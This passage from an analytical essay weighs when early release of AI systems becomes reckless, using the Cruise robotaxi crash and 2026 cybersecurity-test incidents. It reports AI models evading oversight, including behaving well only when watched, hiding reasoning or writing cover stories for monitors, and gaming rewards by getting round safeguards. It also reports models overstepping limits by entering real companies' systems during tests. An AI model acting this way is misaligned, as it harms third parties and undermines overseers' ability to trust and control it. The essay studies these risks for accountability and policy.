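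Whether it makes sense to wait depends partly on what the delay would achieve. A developer with a choice between releasing now and spending another month on tests can compare

benefit of a month's use

with

chance of severe harm × share of that chance the tests would remove × cost of the harm

Suppose the refund agent saves the shop €1,500 a month but has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would cost €200,000. If a month of tests would find such a fault half the time, the tests are worth €2,000 and the shop should wait. If they would find it only a quarter of the time, they are worth €1,000 and the shop should go ahead. Delay improves safety only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. The comparison assumes that the shop could survive the loss, and it does not apply to harms so large that no later benefit could make up for them.

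A second argument is that some people bear the risk without choosing to. A robotaxi can injure cyclists on the same street as well as the passengers who chose to ride in it. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a critic who compares road tests with drug trials. The critic argues that a company whose experimental cancer drug killed patients couldn't excuse itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this argument and the case for early deployment compelling.

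The comparison makes a strong point about consent but leaves out that human drivers also endanger cyclists without their consent. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its human benchmark and 86% fewer with cyclists. If those figures are right, removing its cars now would put bystanders at greater risk. But no such figures existed when the first cars were deployed, and the people who shared the streets with them bore the risk while the data was collected.

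A successful AI system becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. Cities could withdraw Waymo's cars fairly easily in 2024, because people had driven more than 4,000 times as many miles in the same areas over the previous four years. In RAND's first future, self-driving cars eventually drive 80% of all miles. A faulty update could give them all the same dangerous fault overnight, which doesn't happen with human drivers, and a regulator that discovered it couldn't remove the cars without stopping most traffic. Rare faults tend to appear only after very heavy use, so operators may discover the worst ones when the cars are hardest to withdraw.

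The last argument is specific to capable AI systems. Learning from live use assumes that a system's behaviour when the stakes are low predicts its behaviour when they are high. A system that can detect when people are watching, or when it has little to gain from misbehaving, might behave well until the stakes rise. If an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is like this, a million low-stakes tasks without a failure should leave that estimate at about 5%, because the assessor would expect the same record from either kind of model.

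Nobody has shown that a released model is following such a strategy, though models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Gradually raising the refund limit wouldn't solve the problem either, because such a system would pass every stage except the one where it had enough to gain by misbehaving.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A policy of waiting needs a criterion for when to stop waiting. The strictest comes from the guaranteed safe AI programme of Dalrymple and colleagues, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be quantitative rather than absolute, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

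A proof could rule out a harm that must never happen even once, which learning from failures cannot do. It would also reduce the problem of a model that behaves well only when observed, provided the proof covered everything the model could do and didn't depend on its behaviour in tests.

Critics reply that most of the work people give to AI still has neither a specification nor a world model. If developers had to wait for both, they might wait forever while people kept suffering from problems the system could have eased. Supporters can answer that AI may help write specifications and world models, and that narrow tasks need much simpler ones. Both answers are reasonable, but somebody still has to check that the specification matches what people meant.

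The verifier, the programme's third part, has improved the most because AI agents can now write computer-checked proofs cheaply. This makes it practical to prove much more about the code *around* a model. Besides proving its price cap, the shop could prove that its payment tool never pays twice for the same item. A laboratory could prove that a program handling an agent's requests lets through only those on an approved list.

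Even if proofs become easier to produce, they won't define good conduct. A proof that a system takes only permitted actions doesn't show whether a permitted email misleads its reader. Easier proofs also don't reduce doubt about their assumptions. That doubt might even grow for a very capable model, because the model could be good at finding where those assumptions are wrong.

Developers can prove limits on what a system can do, measure how it behaves within those limits, and hold back any use in which a failure not covered by the proofs would be intolerable. This approach suits a refund agent well, but it suits a general-purpose model less well because the model's value comes largely from doing things that nobody specified in advance.

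### The strongest unreleased models

This disagreement became urgent inside two leading AI companies in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control.

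The sources described two problems with learning from live use. Models trained by trial and error become better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting round safeguards. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, a good record in early use would be weak evidence of safety, and developers might miss the failures they were supposed to learn from.

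Some employees think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders access only to products built with them. Some employees also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

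Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Internal use is a form of deployment. The companies have used unreleased models to prove major mathematical results, and Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

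Releasing a system to employees first is normally a cautious step that protects the public well against misuse and bad advice. It is less effective against a model that takes harmful actions itself, because employees may give the model access to the company's code, computers and unreleased research. An internal release may therefore lead to fewer failures but make the worst one more severe.

Keeping a model internal also removes much of the case for early deployment. The public gets fewer of the benefits, outside researchers can't look for faults, and the company sees only the kinds of use its own staff think of. The company could still learn a lot, but only if it treated internal use as live deployment, with written definitions of failure, narrow permissions, and monitors that the model can't alter. The sources' names and the details of the internal tests aren't public, so outsiders can't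 judge how close either company is to that standard.

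## When early adoption becomes reckless

An operator that releases an unproved system and hurts someone may have been reckless, negligent or just unlucky. The *Model Penal Code*, a draft criminal law that many American states have drawn on, helps tell these apart. Under the Code, a person, which can be a company, acts recklessly when they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation. They act negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't.

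Suppose the refund agent pays a stranger. If employees had warned the manager that the identity check was failing, and the manager raised the refund limit anyway, the manager was reckless. If nobody had thought to test the check, the manager may have been negligent. If the shop had tested the check, kept payments small and watched the results, but a fraudster found a new way past the check, the shop took a reasonable risk.

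Whether a decision was reckless therefore doesn't depend on how it turned out. The manager who ignored the warning would have been just as reckless if no fraudster had turned up. Staying ignorant on purpose is no defence either, because a manager who avoids the logs for fear of what they contain already knows there is a risk.

Even a very large risk can be justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the Code, quotes the Code's Reporter on a surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient, but reasonably believes the patient has no safer option. The Reporter also admits that any definition of an unjustifiable risk is circular. A jury has to weigh the risk, the purpose of taking it and what the person knew. Releasing an AI system requires the same judgement, though some features of a release make it much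 harder to justify.

### Why a low average rate doesn't settle the matter

An operator might reply that its risk isn't substantial because its analysis gives a tiny failure rate. But the analysis may be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10% have a chance of one in 100. For a passenger who doesn't know which kind of model this is, the risk is

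0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

That is about one in 1,000, or 10,000 times the risk that the certificate claims. The percentages are invented, and real airliners have a far better record. However, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which careful safety claims turned out to be badly wrong. They give the general rule:

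risk on the next use ≤ p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₂

Here p is the confidence that the safety claim is true, q₁ is the claimed risk, and q₂ is the highest credible risk if the claim is false. The second term usually dominates. The table shows how each change, made on its own, affects the airliner's risk.

| Change | Risk on the next flight |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| The claimed risk falls to one in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
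| Confidence in the claim rises to 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| If the claim is false, the risk is still at most one in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The model completes 10,000 flights without an accident | 1 in 250,000 |

Making the main claim a hundred times stronger achieves nothing. Strigini instead recommends a backup claim, a more modest limit that would hold even if the main argument failed. For the refund shop, a €50 payment cap is such a limit on the size of a loss. The last row uses the most pessimistic assumption about the fault that is consistent with the record, which by then is that it causes an accident about once in 10,000 flights.

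In the original example, the expected ten accidents over 10,000 flights are an average over a 90% chance of almost none and a 10% chance of about 100. Regulators would ground the model after the first accident or two, so the real toll would be far lower. This depends on people noticing the accidents and being able to stop the flights. A system with the same expected risk per use could cause the full harm if its failures were hard to see or its operator couldn't withdraw it.

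Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, suggest that experts seldom state such doubts because treating a verified claim as true is simpler, there is commercial and political pressure to do so, and few people want to defend "gambling with people's lives". But a company that quotes a risk of one in 10 million while its own engineers have a 10% doubt is ignoring nearly all of the risk it knows about.

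### Seven conditions that make a release harder to justify

The case for early release depends on the operator being able to learn from its first failures. It can't do so if the worst failure is irreversible or has no practical limit, as when a system could disable hospitals across a country. Irreversibility alone isn't enough to rule out early release, since deaths are irreversible and we still allow surgery and cars. When the possible harm has no practical limit, the strongest case for early release is an emergency in which waiting is just as dangerous. For example, a country might use a barely tested defence against an epidemic that is already spreading.

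Learning also requires somebody to notice the failures. If nobody does, a clean record is almost no evidence of reliability, and nobody can keep a promise to fix them. It is still reasonable to use a spam filter that can lose an occasional wanted message without anyone finding out, because the usual loss is small.

A failure that people notice may still do its harm before anyone can intervene, so an operator can't rely on human oversight to prevent that harm. Using a system that nobody can stop in time can still be reasonable. Carmakers are right to install airbags, for example, even though nobody can stop one from inflating, because they can test airbags thoroughly before selling the car and each one can hurt only a few people.

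Use can also grow faster than evidence. If a service's use doubles every three months, its confidence horizon is only months, no matter how long it has run without failure, so the operator is always exposing more people than the record can support. Fast growth is sometimes safer, as with a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using. Releasing the fix to only 1% of users for a month would leave the other 99% open to attack.

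Copies of a system may also fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the company has about one failure a day and can deal with it. If they share a single fault, it may have no failures for years and then 1,000 at once. Pan and colleagues cite research finding that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. However, identical copies are easier to repair, and a company can update them all faster than it could retrain as many people. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars to update their software a month after a serious crash.

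The sixth condition is that the people at risk neither benefit nor consent. An operator that keeps the gains and passes the losses to others has little reason to be careful, and its willingness to take the risk is no evidence that the risk is worth taking. Aviation puts people who live under flight paths but never fly at risk without asking each of them, but this doesn't make it reckless, because the risk to them is tiny and public authorities set the rules on their behalf.

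Last, an operator may ignore or hide warnings. Some warnings deserve little weight, and a busy service can't stop for every complaint. Brief secrecy can also be justified, such as when an operator fixes a security hole before describing it in public. Neither reason justifies understanding a warning of serious harm and keeping it from the people who could prevent that harm.

### Which conditions are enough

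Two of the seven can each make a release reckless on their own. Unlimited harm is enough if its chance is more than negligible and the operator could wait or release something safer, because nobody can show that the benefits outweigh a loss with no known limit. Disregarding or hiding a credible warning of serious harm is also enough, since the operator then knows of the risk and may be stopping others from protecting themselves. A promise of later updates, which Koopman and Wagner reject as an excuse for low initial quality, can itself be evidence of recklessness, because an operator that says it will fix a dangerous fault later has admitted that it knows about the fault.

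The other conditions make early adoption reckless only in combination. Missing oversight is tolerable when harm is small or the evidence before release is strong, and fast growth is tolerable when people can see failures and reverse them. When these conditions occur together, they multiply the harm. Suppose a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day does serious harm in one of every 10,000. If its operator notices and shuts it down within a day, there are about 1,000 failures. If nobody notices for 90 days, there are 90,000, or about 300,000 if use also doubles every 30 days. A lack of consent doesn't change these numbers, but the operator must show a larger benefit because the people harmed never agreed to the risk.

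### Cruise's crash in October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi, and fled. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructs what happened next, mainly from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped on top of her. Its software had lost track of her and mistook the collision for a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

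The car sent a request for guidance to Cruise's remote staff in Arizona but didn't wait for an answer. By the time they could have acted, the dragging was well under way. The woman wasn't a passenger and had not agreed to take part in a trial.

Emergency services had already complained dozens of times about Cruise and other robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. In August a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire engine with its siren on, and the two collided. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then limited the number of cars Cruise could run. Despite these warnings, Cruise kept expanding within that limit and planned to launch in Los Angeles and other cities.

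These warnings concerned other faults, so they don't show that Cruise knew its cars might drag someone. Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" when they first analysed the crash. Koopman counters that one vehicle knocking a pedestrian into the path of another is quite foreseeable. If Koopman is right, Cruise should have seen the risk but didn't, which suggests it was negligent up to that evening.

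Cruise's decision the next morning is harder to defend. By 3:45 a.m., at least 100 employees had received word of the dragging. Cruise still kept its cars on the road for three weeks, until the state suspended its permits on October 24. The company cited its overall safety record and called the crash an "extremely rare event". But the rarity of such collisions doesn't affect what the car would do in the next one, and Cruise now knew that its software could lose track of a person under the car and drive on. Unless Cruise had some other protection in place, keeping the cars running looks reckless under the Code's definition.

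Cruise also kept the warning from others. It showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. It arranged for officials to see the full video but didn't mention the dragging, and some of them apparently missed it. According to the *Consent Order*, an agreement between Cruise and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, Cruise's written reports of October 3 and October 11 left out the dragging, and Cruise first described it in a report on November 3. NHTSA had received the full video on October 3, but a regulator that reads many crash reports relies on the written account.

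Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco, it also admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and meet conditions for three years in return for deferred prosecution. Both settlements concern Cruise's reports to NHTSA, so neither establishes whether running the cars was reckless.

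At the time, Cruise chose to let the video "speak for itself" and to stress that the other driver had caused the crash. Investigators hired by Cruise found no conclusive evidence that its own employees, as opposed to contractors, knew of the dragging before early the next morning. But *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) quotes them criticizing "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise published the findings, and prosecutors gave it credit for cooperating and for parting with the employees responsible. Cruise told NHTSA that it had reviewed its other crash reports in good faith, and it added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

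### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies had serious failures in tests meant to make their releases safer. The companies hire outside firms to measure how well a model can attack computers, normally on an isolated network with fictional targets. One of these firms, Irregular, mistakenly ran tests that were connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations.

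Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. In six of the runs, Claude had gained access to outside systems, affecting three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but one of the six put malicious software on 15 real computers. The earliest incident dated from April, yet neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of them, and nor had the two victims that Anthropic could reach. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs.

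Anthropic first argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's alignment, because it had told Claude that there was no internet access. In September it withdrew much of that defence. It had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It also concluded that its models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had shown "recklessness", by which it meant a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. That term describes the models' behaviour, and whether a company was reckless depends instead on what its staff knew when they ran the model.

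Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had inadvertently given a model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed and that it involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

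Google's case became public on September 18, although the tests had taken place in May. In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Google's Heather Adkins replies that Gemini treated the three targets as part of the test and stopped each time it identified them as real companies. Google made sure the three companies knew about the incidents, and Irregular changed its procedures. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

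In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the incidents quiet for months. Irregular says it notified the companies in late July, which would mean Google had known for under two months. Telling the victims was the most urgent duty. Publishing the incidents earlier would have added less, because other companies had already disclosed the same fault.

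Several of the seven conditions were present. The victims had no part in the tests, the intrusions went unnoticed for weeks or months, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. One supplier's mistake also affected several companies, so their safety programmes were less independent than they looked. Pan and colleagues count the incidents as failures of oversight as well as of the models.

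Conscious disregard is harder to establish. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open. If that is true, negligence fits better than recklessness. The lapse was still serious because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that protect its public models, which made isolation the main protection. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand, which is ordinary network engineering, could have prevented the incidents. Koopman and Wagner caution developers against using the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse to neglect established practice in the conventional parts of a system.

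A critic could go further, because Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models. It knew that a model might go too far, even if it didn't know that the model had a way to do so. The strength of this argument depends on what Anthropic's staff knew and discussed. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

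Since July, ignorance has been a much weaker excuse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the worst incident, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Suppose a company is 99% sure that a test is isolated, and its model would attack outside systems 30% of the time if it weren't. The risk of an attack is then

0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%

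or about one in 330. The simulation may not predict real behaviour well, but a company that now runs such a test without checking the connection is taking a risk it knows about. Monitoring may not save it, either. Some new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning persuaded them that the surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so whether this was reckless depends on whether the testers' precautions and the value of the test justified the risk.

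### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale, collecting and analysing data on their performance throughout their lifetime. Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or within ten if someone has died. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the Act would cover an AI interviewer like the one Zhang and Esposito studied, though it probably wouldn't cover the refund agent.

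Most operators don't have to meet these duties yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

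In the United States, the rules for self-driving cars are more specific. At the time Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian, companies had to report certain crashes to NHTSA within one day, update the report on the tenth day and add any important new information the following month. They had to describe events before, during and after the crash, so leaving out the dragging broke the rules. Each day of a violation counted separately towards the penalty.

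The settlement with NHTSA put Cruise under closer monitoring for at least two years. Every 90 days it had to report its mileage by postal area, its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations. It also had to name the safety benchmarks it would meet before expanding and those that would make it cut back. A careful operator would write down similar conditions before a staged rollout, but Cruise did not have to disclose its own to a regulator until someone had been badly hurt.

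A company can meet every reporting deadline and still be reckless, since reporting an incident promptly doesn't justify the risk that led to it. Reporting duties help mainly by making warnings harder to hide. American lawmakers are still asking for such duties for tests of unreleased models. In an August 2026 letter about Meta's incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". It urged federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules before "a more consequential incident" occurs.
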